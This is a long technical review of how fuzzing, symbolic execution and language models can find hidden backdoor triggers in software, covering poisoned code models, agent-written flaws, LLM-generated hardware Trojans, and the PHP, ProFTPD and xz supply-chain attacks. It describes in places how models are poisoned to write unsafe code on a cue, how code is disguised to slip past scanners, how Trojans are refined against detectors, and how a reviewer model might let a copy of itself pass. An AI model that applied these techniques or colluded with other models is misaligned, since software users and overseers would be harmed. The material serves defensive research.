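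Language models are useful for proposing where to look, what to invert and which parts of the program's environment to fake. These choices are hard to automate in other ways, and a bad proposal does little harm if a real run checks it. Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, combined language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution in one system. The competition tested finding and repairing ordinary vulnerabilities in open-source software, so the win doesn't show that the combination would detect a silent payload.

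Testers cannot, however, run code to check a model's opinion that it is harmless. If testers had used such opinions to shorten the list of branches to examine, the agent's mistake about dnsmasq would have removed the backdoor from the search. It is safer to let a model add branches or move them up the list, and to remove one only when a solver has ruled it out or a person has understood what the code is for. This makes the list longer, which is a real drawback because the models raise so many alarms.

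#### When the reviewer resembles the author

The problem gets worse when a language model wrote the code, because a similar model may review it. If the first model left in a test login because such logins are common in its training data, a reviewer with the same training may also fail to flag it. If someone poisoned the model to write a certain user name into login pages, the poisoning might also lead it to approve that user name. A model with an aim of its own could recognise code written by a copy of itself and let it pass. None of the experiments above measured how often any of this happens, since people planted the backdoors in BinaryAudit.

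A reviewer model from a different developer would help with some of these cases, and so would a second version of the code from such a model. But attackers can test their code on any publicly available model before they release it. Grabowski and colleagues expect them to do so, and see this as a reason for defenders to use private models.

Running the code protects against a reviewer's false reports but not against bugs the reviewer misses. Luo and colleagues note that if an attacker deliberately misled the model inside ConcoLLMic, the tool would discard the resulting useless inputs but could still miss bugs. A shared blind spot could also cause missed bugs. A model picks the branches to reverse in ConcoLLMic and the shapes of the data structures in Gordian, so either tool can pass over a trigger without any sign of this in its results. A plain fuzzer or an unaided concolic engine is often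 slower to reach difficult code, but it chooses inputs without judging whether the code looks harmless, so it is worth giving one of them part of the computing time even when the model-driven tool has better coverage.

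## What has been found in code written by language models?

Most studies of model-written code count accidental flaws, such as a missing check on a number. In others, researchers tamper with a model or its prompt so that it writes harmful code. Very few studies involve model-written programs that themselves contain a hidden trigger, and the clearest examples come from chip design.

### Accidental flaws

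In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 programming tasks each and reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. For 1,055 of the findings, the solver Z3 also supplied a value that causes the fault. They checked the programs with COBALT, a tool from Cobalt AI, the company they founded. Because a high count helps promote the tool, the way COBALT identifies vulnerabilities deserves scrutiny.

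A typical flaw is this line of C, which reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

COBALT first searches the code for known patterns, such as a memory request with no overflow check. It then gives Z3 a formula for the faulty arithmetic. For a request to store n four-byte integers, the formula is 4n < n, where n can be any 32-bit number. One solution is n = 2^30 + 1, for which 4n wraps round to 4. The program would reserve room for one integer and overwrite other memory with about a billion more.

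Z3 has proved only that the arithmetic can wrap, though Blain and Noiseux call such findings formally proven. The formula leaves out the branches that lead to the line, which a concolic engine would have included. If the rest of the program never lets n exceed 1,000, the solver's value cannot occur. The formula also assumes 32-bit sizes. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, so the program would just request about four gigabytes.

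Only seven of the findings were run, in small harnesses built for the purpose, and six produced the predicted fault. One of the six was a weak password hash that was cracked with a precomputed table, so it hardly tests the solver. More than a thousand solver-backed findings were never run.

Blain and Noiseux also report that six standard analysis tools missed 97.8% of the solver-backed findings in an earlier set of 250 programs. The tools caught two of the 90 findings, both because the code also used a risky string function. The comparison starts from COBALT's own findings, so COBALT can't miss any. Blain and Noiseux attribute the gap to overflow in memory requests, but 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, whose integers don't overflow. The result is good evidence that standard tools overlook this kind of overflow in C, but it doesn't show which tool finds the most flaws overall.

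Asking for secure code lowered the share of flawed programs in the earlier set only slightly, from 64.8% to 60.8%. Yet when Blain and Noiseux asked the models to review the security of 89 of their own solver-backed programs, the models flagged 70 as vulnerable.

#### Comparing models with people

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares 7,223 C++ programs written by three open models for 851 competitive-programming tasks with 1,695 human solutions. Sanitizers caught memory or arithmetic errors in 9.3% of the models' programs and 2.6% of the human ones. The models' programs also failed more tests, but after adjustment for that, their odds of having such an error were about twice those of the human programs.

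ESBMC, a bounded model checker, gave the opposite ranking. Among the programs it could decide, it reported a violation in 56.9% of the models' programs and 60.1% of the human ones. ESBMC turns a program into formulas and uses a solver to check every input, but it follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations.

One reason these rates are so high is that ESBMC allows any input. It reported that one program would overflow if n were the lowest possible 32-bit integer, which no valid input to that task could contain. Its clean verdicts were also unreliable, because the team had set it to check only the first ten iterations of each loop. In 99 programs that ESBMC passed, the sanitizers found an error on the ordinary test inputs. One had a counter that overflowed after 2^31 iterations.

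At least one method flagged 1,817 of the programs that both could examine, and both flagged 120. A team would therefore get very different results depending on which method it used. Neither Mahmud's team nor Blain and Noiseux tested the strongest models of the time, so the rates they found are a poor guide to current models.

#### Checking against a correct answer

ESBMC had no information about what each program should do. ACCA, the method presented in *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues, 2023), gets this information from a reference solution. It uses angr to run a model's assembly code and the reference code from the same symbolic starting state, then compares the registers, flags, stack and path conditions at the end of every path. If the reference puts 5 into the register DL and the model's code puts it into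 BL, ACCA rejects the code, although the two texts differ by one letter. A check takes about 0.17 seconds, and the verdicts correlated strongly with those of human reviewers (0.84 on average).

ACCA should also reject code with a hidden trigger, because the trigger adds a path that the reference doesn't have. It rejects any code that hasn't finished after 100 steps, which is a sensible default for a backdoor search. But the evaluation included no planted triggers, and even the multi-line samples had at most 18 instructions. ACCA also needs an existing reference for every check.

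### Models that write harmful code on cue

An attacker can plant a prompt trigger in a code model by publishing files that pair a cue with unsafe code, then waiting for someone to train a model on them. Path exploration helps only if the program the model writes also has its own trigger.

The attack in *Poison with Style* (2026) poisons a model so that a cue hidden in the prompt's formatting makes it write vulnerable code. Its baseline, the Sleeper Agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), used a fixed cue. For flaws in input validation, the poisoned model in *Poison with Style* wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the cue and 5.8% of prompts without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%. A missing input check is present every time the generated code runs, so an ordinary security test can find it.

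Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, added a disguise. Their attack, CodeBreaker, can make a model build web pages through the library jinja2 directly, which bypasses the protection that the web framework Flask gives against malicious text from visitors. Security scanners recognise the usual form of this call. The team therefore had GPT-4 rewrite it repeatedly until three scanners missed it, favouring versions that changed the code least, and then tried the results on two more scanners. One disguised version simply loads the library under another name:

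```python
alias = __import__("jinja2")
```

This gets past tools that read the code, but the program still behaves the same when it runs. A tester could enter a short script as a user name and see whether the page executes it.

*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tampers with the prompt rather than the model. The attacker, who might run a service that promises to improve people's prompts, adds worked examples, instructions and a cue, such as a comment containing the words "syzygy quincunx susurrus". In one test, the models were asked for a program that prints a letter followed by "UPC". Their programs printed the correct text, but first installed a package called py_manager and called a function that gave the attacker remote access. The attack's average success rate was as high as 99.34%, and the models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

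The payload runs every time here too. Tests that check only the printed answer would pass, but a sandbox that records network connections would expose the attack on the first run. However, most of the harmful code is in the package, and the attacker could add a date check there. A symbolic engine that analysed only the model's program and replaced the package with a stand-in could not find that date.

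A customer can also test the model before using it. CodeScan, which Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, lets them do this without knowing the cue. It appends one candidate word or symbol at a time to a set of harmless prompts and collects the code the model writes next. If the same structure keeps appearing, a second language model checks whether it is vulnerable. CodeScan compares structures instead of exact text, so changes to variable names don't hide the pattern.

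On 117 models, CodeScan reached an average F1 score of about 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The tester has to choose the types of vulnerability in advance, and the trial covered three. All the attacks aimed at known unsafe patterns, so the score doesn't show whether CodeScan would detect a model that adds a secret user name to login pages.

### Programs with a trigger of their own

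No published study seems to have run concolic or symbolic tools on model-written software with planted input triggers. A few studies come close.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tried to make coding agents write such software. They used experimental agents that test themselves on a set of tasks and then rewrite their own instructions and tools. The attacker controlled only the tasks. In one set, every test server had an untrusted security certificate, so a program could pass only by turning off the certificate check. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote itself instructions that often led it to turn off the check in new, harmless tasks as well. This flaw is present every time the program runs, and a test with one bad certificate would reveal it.

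In another set of tasks, Roesner and Kohno tried to teach the agents a true hidden trigger, a keyword that makes a program return sensitive data. This was much less effective, possibly because turning off a check looks like a general fix for failed connections, while a secret keyword is useful only in the tasks that require it. The researchers caution that their failed attempts don't show that such attacks are impossible.

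In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used poisoned examples to make language models write faulty control programs for robots when certain words appeared in the request. The programs had a second trigger, so the fault stayed dormant until the robot saw a particular object. A solver would struggle to construct a camera image that an image-recognition network labels as that object, but a tester could replace the network with a stand-in that returns any label, then explore what the program does with each one. The attacker may have hidden the check inside a function with a harmless name, so the tester would need that function's code as well.

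#### Hidden triggers in chip designs

The most direct evidence that models can write rare triggers on request comes from hardware. Chip designers describe circuits in code, and a hidden trigger and payload in that code is called a hardware Trojan. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 add 15 Trojans to designs that included a processor, a memory controller and an AES encryption circuit. They told the model to use triggers with a probability below 0.01%. All 15 designs still behaved normally on up to 100,000 random inputs, and the Trojans worked when the team applied the inputs that trigger them.

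In the AES circuit, the trigger requires three 4-bit pieces of the incoming text to equal fixed values. A fourth piece, combined by XOR with four bits of the key, must equal another fixed value. Each condition has a 1 in 16 chance of holding, so all four hold for one random input in 65,536. The circuit must also be idle. If each of 100,000 random tests had started a new encryption on an idle circuit, they would have hit the trigger about 1.5 times on average. A longer or better-designed random test would probably have found it.

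A solver should find this trigger easily, because its conditions are the same kind of XOR and equality check as the first one in the function f. Thangellamudi and colleagues describe no such search, and they hand-wrote the tests that set off the Trojans. They also state that the Trojans resist hardware fuzzers, but give no results from running one. The payload makes the circuit keep the previous text instead of loading the new one, so comparing its output with that of any correct AES program would reveal the error.

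An attacker can also have a model revise its Trojans using feedback from a detector. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed models the results whenever a neural network detected their Trojan, then let them try again, up to four times. As many as 68.75% of the Trojans evaded detection. The same loop could use a concolic engine as the detector, and a model would probably soon use a cryptographic hash to hide the trigger. Refusals may not prevent this. Sreekumar and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because they expected it to refuse, yet it wrote all the Trojans in CITADEL.

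### Is generated code easier to test?

Generated code has some advantages for a tester, who can often learn from the request what the program should do and can ask the model for small functions or a different version.

*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed 1,152 model-written programs for 96 algorithmic tasks. For each task, a language model read the description, extracted limits such as "n is between 1 and 1,000,000", and wrote a harness that kept inputs within them. This avoids many of the impossible inputs that ESBMC reported. Adding SAFuzz to ordinary unit tests raised the share of bugs detected from 67.3% to 79.5%. These figures come from a set with unusually many bugs, because half of the prompts were designed to push the model towards mistakes.

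SAFuzz is less suited to hidden triggers. Its oracles detect crashes, timeouts, overflow and different answers to the same input, so it would miss a program that always gives the wrong price for one particular order. It also saves time by skipping programs that a classifier rates as low-risk, which might include an otherwise tidy program with a secret user name. An attacker can send values outside the input limits, so a backdoor search should also cover inputs that the program is supposed to reject.

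Results from Mahmud's team give some support to the option of a rewrite. At first, ESBMC reached a verdict on only 21.7% of the programs, often because it couldn't read one popular header file. Three small edits, which did not change what the programs did, raised this to 39.9%. A tester could instead tell the model to avoid the troublesome constructs from the start. But this wouldn't solve everything, because one of the models never used that header and ESBMC still decided only a third of its programs. Even after the edits, ESBMC ran out of time on about a third of all the programs, although they were short solutions to self-contained problems.

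A tester can also compare several generated versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a proposal to treat disagreement between versions as a sign of error when no reference exists. Repeated failures may point to an unclear specification, according to the same paper. Testers have a harder time knowing how independent the versions are. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that earlier studies generated multiple versions without establishing how much their failures differed.

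Language and libraries often cancel these advantages. Models write a lot of Python and JavaScript, and symbolic engines are weaker for these languages than for C. Even a ten-line Python function may call packages with thousands of lines, and the engine has to follow those calls.

Suppose a company's agents write 1,000 short functions a day, and ESBMC performs as it did for Mahmud's team. With a limit of 60 seconds per function, checking them all would take at most 17 hours on one processor core, which costs little. But ESBMC would leave about 600 functions undecided and report violations in about 230 others, many of them for inputs that shouldn't occur. A person or another tool would have to sort through these results every day.

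### The missing experiment

A useful experiment could start with 120 small programs from several models, half in C and half in Python, each with written requirements. They might check logins, calculate prices or read simple files. For each program, the researchers would make a copy with a planted trigger, so that every backdoored program had a clean twin. People would plant half of the triggers and models the other half, and the testers would not know which copy was which. Six types of trigger, with 20 examples each, would cover the main difficulties:

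| Trigger | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | the user name "qz81-adm" | easy for a solver or a modern fuzzer once the harness reaches it |
| Relation between fields | two order numbers whose product has a chosen value | needs arithmetic that fuzzers handle poorly |
| Sequence | a password reset followed by a certain login | needs the right two messages in order |
| Date | any login after 1 January 2030 | needs a symbolic clock |
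| Ordinary-looking logic | a rare combination of 65 yes-or-no settings | may leave no untested branch |
| Hash | a password whose SHA-256 value matches a stored one | beyond any search if the password is long and random |

Half of the payloads should bypass a login or start a shell, and the other half should only return a wrong value. Comparing the two halves would show whether a tool failed to reach the hidden code or reached it without flagging it.

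The tools should include random testing as a baseline, AFL++ with comparison splitting and copying switched on, a conventional symbolic or concolic engine for each language, and a model-driven tool such as ConcoLLMic. A language model that only reads the code would be a useful fifth. The tools that run code should use the same harnesses and two oracles, a comparison of system calls and a comparison with an independently written program.

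Each tool would get ten attempts at each program, because fuzzers and language models give different results each time. Each attempt would last ten minutes, about what open-source projects allow for fuzzing a code change. That comes to 2,000 hours of processor time, or 31 hours on a 64-core machine. A second trial could give 40 of the programs eight hours per attempt, the time limit that Kokkonis and colleagues used for ROSA, and would take about ten days on the same machine.

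The main results would be how often each tool reached the trigger, how often it reported the behaviour as suspicious, and how many minutes a person spent on its reports. The researchers should count a program that a tool can't read as a failure instead of leaving it out. The most serious error would be to report that a tool had explored every path when it had missed a trigger. For the hashed triggers, a good tool would report that one branch remained unexplored.

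The 120 clean twins would give only a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. Even if a tool raised no alarms on them, its true rate could be as high as about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. Kokkonis and colleagues used 432 clean pairs of program versions to test LILY. Clean model-written programs are easy to produce, and if a tool raised no alarms on 3,000 of them, its true rate would be at most about 0.1%, with the same confidence.

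In a first round, the people and models planting the triggers shouldn't know which tools the testers will use. In a second round, they should have the tools and several attempts to evade them, as in TrojanGYM. Comparing each tool's results across the two rounds would show how much its success depends on the attacker not having prepared for it.

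## Can these methods keep backdoors out of the software supply chain?

Half the programs in the experiment proposed above would contain a trigger. In a real project, almost none of the changes contain one, and testers have only minutes to check each change.

A program's supply chain is everything that goes into it before it reaches its users, including the libraries it depends on, the repository that holds its source code and the servers that distribute it. *Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines a supply chain attack as the "nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". The idea dates back at least to 1974, when a US Air Force report on the operating system Multics raised the possibility of a "trap door" in an innocent system call (Cox, *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*). Given one very unlikely input, the call would let a program read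 or change the kernel's memory.

### A commit, a package and a dependency

On 28 March 2021, someone added a backdoor to the source code of PHP, a language that many websites run on. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reprints the added code, which looks for a request header called User-Agentt, with a second t. If the header contains the word "zerodium", PHP skips the header's first eight characters and runs the rest as code.

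The commit (a recorded change to the source) carried the name of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and the message "[skip-ci] Fix typo". Git, the version-control system, lets committers enter any name. Developers commonly use the bracketed tag to tell a project's continuous integration (CI) system, which builds and tests each change, to skip a commit. Nikita Popov, another maintainer, removed the code, but seven hours later a second commit restored it under Popov's own name. The maintainers removed it permanently within 12 hours, before any release contained it. They first suspected a break-in on their server, but later learned from the access logs that the attacker had logged in with passwords. Popov's *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021) announced a move to GitHub, with two-factor login for everyone who could change the code.

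In November 2010, attackers replaced a finished package of the file server ProFTPD, as others did with vsFTPd the following year. According to CERT-Renater's *ProFTPD Compromise Report* (2010), they probably broke into the project's main download server through an unpatched flaw in its own FTP software. Official mirrors copied their files from that server, so the mirrors probably distributed the doctored version for about four days before the project replaced it. The trigger was the HELP command that ROSA later found, and Softpedia (2010) reported that it worked without a login.

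A third way in is through a dependency. The attacker leaves the target program alone and tampers with a library that it loads.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool, and most of its work happens in a library called liblzma. OpenSSH, which handles remote logins on most Linux servers, doesn't use liblzma directly. But Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH's server program, sshd, to report its status to the system manager, and the library for that loads liblzma. On those systems, code planted in the compression library runs inside the program that checks logins.

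The attacker spent more than two years preparing. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless patch from someone called Jia Tan in October 2021. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, and from April 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and published a release in March 2023.

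In February 2024, Tan added the backdoor in two places. Most of it was in the Git repository, compressed and scrambled inside two files that looked like test data for the decompressor. Compression projects normally contain such files, and nobody can review them by reading. The rest was a modified build file, build-to-host.m4, which unpacked the two files and existed only in the release package for version 5.6.0. Release packages often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra one raised no suspicion.

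Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, and Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) explain what happened when a distribution built the package:

1. The modified build file decoded a script from the first test file and ran it.
2. The script quit unless it found a 64-bit Linux system on Intel-type processors, the gcc compiler, the GNU linker and a Debian or RPM package build. It also required ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts.
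3. If all these conditions held, the script extracted compiled code from the second test file and linked it into liblzma.
4. When sshd started, ifunc ran that code very early. The code then redirected one of sshd's cryptographic functions, RSA_public_decrypt, to a version of its own.

To use the backdoor, the attacker connects to the server and presents a certificate with a command hidden in its key. The backdoor tests the hidden data against a simple fingerprint, decrypts it, and verifies a digital signature that only the attacker can make (Filippo Valsorda's first analysis, reposted by Patrakov, 2024). It then passes the command to the system's shell. The signature also covers the server's own key, so nobody can record an attack on one server and replay it on another.

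Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes the fingerprint as a calculation in which the program multiplies two fields and adds a third, and the result must lie between 0 and 3. A solver could satisfy that condition at once, but the signature check would then stop it. If the signature is wrong, sshd carries on as normal. Valsorda therefore concluded that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for infected servers unless the backdoor had a bug.

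#### What happened to the public fuzzing

Google's OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed open-source projects for free since 2016, and by August 2023 it had helped to fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. In March 2023, Tan changed the settings for xz so that bug reports went to Tan. In July, Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off ifunc in its copy of xz, saying that ifunc was incompatible with a sanitizer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) found that a program had labelled the request ready to merge because Tan was a listed contact with a record of contributions. Someone at OSS-Fuzz approved it soon afterwards.

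Bachmeyer (2024), in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, suspects that the July change turned ifunc off to keep the backdoor out of the fuzzed copy, since the script quits when ifunc is off. That may be right, but the precaution was hardly necessary, because the script also quits outside a Debian or RPM package build and the modified build file wasn't in the repository. Even with the backdoor present, a fuzzer that feeds compressed files to liblzma would never have sent sshd a signed certificate. Cox says the July change may well have been innocuous on its own. It could still have helped the attacker by hiding ordinary bugs that might have drawn attention to the new ifunc code. Gentoo users began to see crashes on the day of the 5.6.0 release, apparently from such a bug.

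#### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund traced the delay to code that searched through tables of function names in memory each time sshd started. He published the finding on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release distributions.

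More than three weeks earlier, on 4 March, Red Hat's distributions had begun to report errors from Valgrind, a standard tool that checks how programs use memory, in the function where the backdoor started. Valgrind had detected a bug in the backdoor, but everyone took it for an ordinary bug. The report went for an explanation to Tan, the attacker, who fixed the bug in version 5.6.1. Rich Jones (2024), who worked on the problem for Fedora, wrote afterwards that the team had cooperated with xz in good faith. Jones thought that even days of inspecting the package would probably not have exposed the backdoor.

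### Comparing each version with the last

LILY, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues presented in 2026, looks for backdoors in changes to a program. It is meant to run in two places: in a project's CI system, on each commit, and at a Linux distribution, on each new release of a package. Like ROSA, it records which types of system call a program makes, but it also uses the previous version for comparison:

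1. LILY takes the inputs that the fuzzer saved while testing earlier versions and runs them on the new version. The sets of system calls they produce count as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces one of the normal sets, LILY ignores it.
3. If an input produces a different set, LILY runs it on the old version too. If the old version makes the same calls, the change didn't cause the behaviour, and LILY ignores it.
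4. Otherwise it reports the input, along with the changed lines that the input executed or that led to the unusual calls.

The first step uses the new version so that legitimate changes don't cause false alarms. If an update makes a server write a log entry for every visitor, most of the saved inputs will produce the extra call, so it will be treated as normal. A backdoor's calls appear only when an input satisfies the trigger. The saved inputs are unlikely to satisfy it because the fuzzer saved them before the trigger existed.

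The doctored vsFTPd differed from the previous release in 1,407 lines across five files. LILY's report contained seven lines from one file, and those lines showed the program opening a network port and starting a shell. Across all the releases in the trial, the reports averaged twelve lines or fewer per program, even when the update had changed two million lines.

Kokkonis and colleagues planted backdoors in 13 commits and 50 releases of widely used programs and ran LILY 20 times on each. It detected the backdoor in 90% of the commit runs and 83% of the release runs. It detected every backdoor at least once, but for ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile it succeeded in fewer than half of the release runs because the older versions came with poor fuzzing harnesses.

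They also ran it on 432 safe commits and 50 safe releases, and tried each half of the rule separately:

| What LILY reports | False alarms, safe commits | False alarms, safe releases |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour unusual for the new version | 14% of runs | 20% of runs |
| Behaviour absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Only behaviour that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Combining the two conditions makes the tool practical, but the 4.3% is an average over very uneven results. Two updates to the sound library libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. LILY flagged both updates in every run, so rerunning it would not have cleared them.

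#### How far the detection rates carry over

The 90% applies to backdoors in code that the fuzzer can reach. LILY caught every planted backdoor at least once, so the harnesses must reach all of them. Average coverage of ordinary code changes was only 32%, and LILY would miss a backdoor in the uncovered lines. Kokkonis and colleagues found that modern harnesses usually bring coverage of changed code close to 100%, so better harnesses would probably do more for detection than a better oracle.

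Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that LILY could have stopped the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd attacks. It detected the PHP backdoor in 16 of 20 commit runs. But the real PHP commit included a request to skip the tests, so LILY would not have run if it had been a job in a CI system that followed the request. They recommend running it as an independent service that a project's developers can't switch off.

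They don't make the same claim for xz. The signature check would have kept the fuzzer from reaching the payload. LILY would not have flagged the slow start of sshd either, even if it had involved new system calls, because it happened on every run and LILY treats whatever the new version always does as normal. A simple comparison of login times between the two versions would have shown the difference, if the testers used the packaged sshd.

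Kokkonis and colleagues discuss other ways to evade LILY. An attacker could limit the payload to combinations of system calls that the program already makes, which they consider difficult but can't rule out. Splitting the backdoor over several commits worked poorly in their test. Contaminating the saved inputs, so that LILY learned the backdoor's behaviour as normal, worked better. With 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode discards suspicious saved inputs and restores the original detection rates, but it raises false alarms to about 2.5% and 18%. They suggest using this mode on a random sample of changes, so that an attacker can't know which ones it will check.

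### Two hundred false alarms for one backdoor

Nobody knows what proportion of commits are malicious. If it is one in 100,000, then in 100,000 commits LILY would raise a false alarm on about 0.2% of the 99,999 benign ones, or about 200, and would have a 90% chance of flagging the malicious one. About one alarm in 220 would be real.

If each report takes ten minutes to check, 200 reports take about 33 hours per 100,000 commits, which is still manageable. Either half of LILY's rule alone would raise more than 10,000 alarms. An earlier tool that Kokkonis and colleagues cite, which looks for unusual behaviour by contributors, had a false-alarm rate of almost 11% and would raise about as many.

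The larger risk is that a reviewer accepts a plausible excuse for a real alarm, as happened with the Valgrind warning. A reviewer can check the excuse by running the input that comes with each LILY report.

Running LILY more times on each commit would catch more backdoors but raise more false alarms. Over 20 runs, it caught all 13 planted commits at least once and flagged seven of the 432 safe ones. At that rate, 100,000 commits would produce about 1,600 false alarms. These estimates are rough because PHP accounted for 12 of the 17 false alarms on commits, and another set of projects could give quite different figures.

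### A new program has no old version

When a coding agent has just written a program from scratch, LILY has no earlier version to run and no saved inputs. All of the program's behavior is new, so the second half of the rule excludes nothing. The tester would have to use ROSA instead, which needs only one version but takes much longer and leaves more inputs for a person to check.

If the first version contains a backdoor and the tester accepts it as the baseline, LILY will not flag the trigger in any later version, because the old program behaves the same way. Kokkonis and colleagues advise a full audit with ROSA first, then LILY for the changes.

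LILY becomes useful once agents start editing an audited program. If they make 1,000 commits a day and the 0.2% false-alarm rate holds, a person would have to check about two false alarms a day. That rate may not hold if the agents often rewrite large parts of the program. All 12 PHP false alarms came from merges with huge, scattered changes, and an agent's rewrite could look similar.

The agent shouldn't control the harness either. According to Lins and colleagues, a Google engineer explained after the xz attack that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests. An agent that writes both a program and its harness also decides what gets tested, and could leave a function untested by mistake or on purpose.

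### Code outside the tested program

LILY and the other tools test programs that have already been built. A build script runs before that, often with access to the developer's files and passwords. It can check where it is running and do nothing during a test, as the xz script did. Many package managers let a package run its own code during installation, so a payload can finish running before a test calls any of the package's functions. A tester who compiles the reviewed source may also be testing a different program from the one that users download.

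#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, in the same conditions, gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If a published program doesn't match the rebuilt one, either the build conditions differed or someone tampered with it. This check doesn't require finding the trigger or having an oracle for bad behaviour, so it also works on a payload that runs only when it receives a valid cryptographic signature.

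Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building xz once from the maintainer's release package and once from GitHub's automatic copy of the repository, then comparing the results. Malka notes that comparing the package directly with the repository would raise constant false alarms, since honest packages contain extra files such as manuals and configuration scripts. Those files shouldn't change the compiled program, so the two builds should match if the package is honest.

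The comparison has to be run on a system the attacker is targeting. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, uses neither Debian nor RPM packages, so the malicious script would have quit there and the two builds might well have matched, whereas on Debian they would have differed. If Tan had also put the modified build file into the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor. Reproducible builds show that a program matches its source, so they don't help against a malicious commit like the one in PHP.

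#### Provenance

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source, build instructions and machine produced a file, while an ordinary signature identifies only the signer. Checking signatures would have exposed the ProFTPD package, because the attackers had replaced the files but presumably lacked the maintainer's key. Checking signatures did not help with xz, because Tan was a maintainer and had signed the malicious package.

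If distributions had accepted only packages that an independent service had built directly from the repository, the attacker would have had to commit the extra build file openly. Other developers could then have reviewed it, and LILY could at least have tested the result. According to *Security warning about xz library compromise*, some projects, including glibc and Valgrind, already have fully automated release packages generated from Git.

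#### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what a program can do, whether or not anyone has found its trigger. An image library that can't open network connections or start other programs can't give an attacker a remote shell. Builds and installations can be sandboxed too. A build with no network access that can write only to its own folder can't send away a developer's passwords, but it can still put a backdoor into the program it produces, which is all the xz script had to do.

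Sandboxes also need testing. In February 2024, Tan changed the check that decides whether to build xz with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts a program's access to files. The change added a stray full stop (sjw, 2024), so the check always failed and the build left out the sandbox without an error message. A test that ran the finished program and tried to open a forbidden file would have caught this.

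A sandbox can do less for sshd, because the program's job is to start shells for users, including root. Reducing the amount of code that runs inside such a program helps more. Five days after the release of xz 5.6.0, a contributor proposed that the system manager's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to remove unneeded dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox believes the change would have defeated the attack, although nobody involved in making it knew there was an attack.
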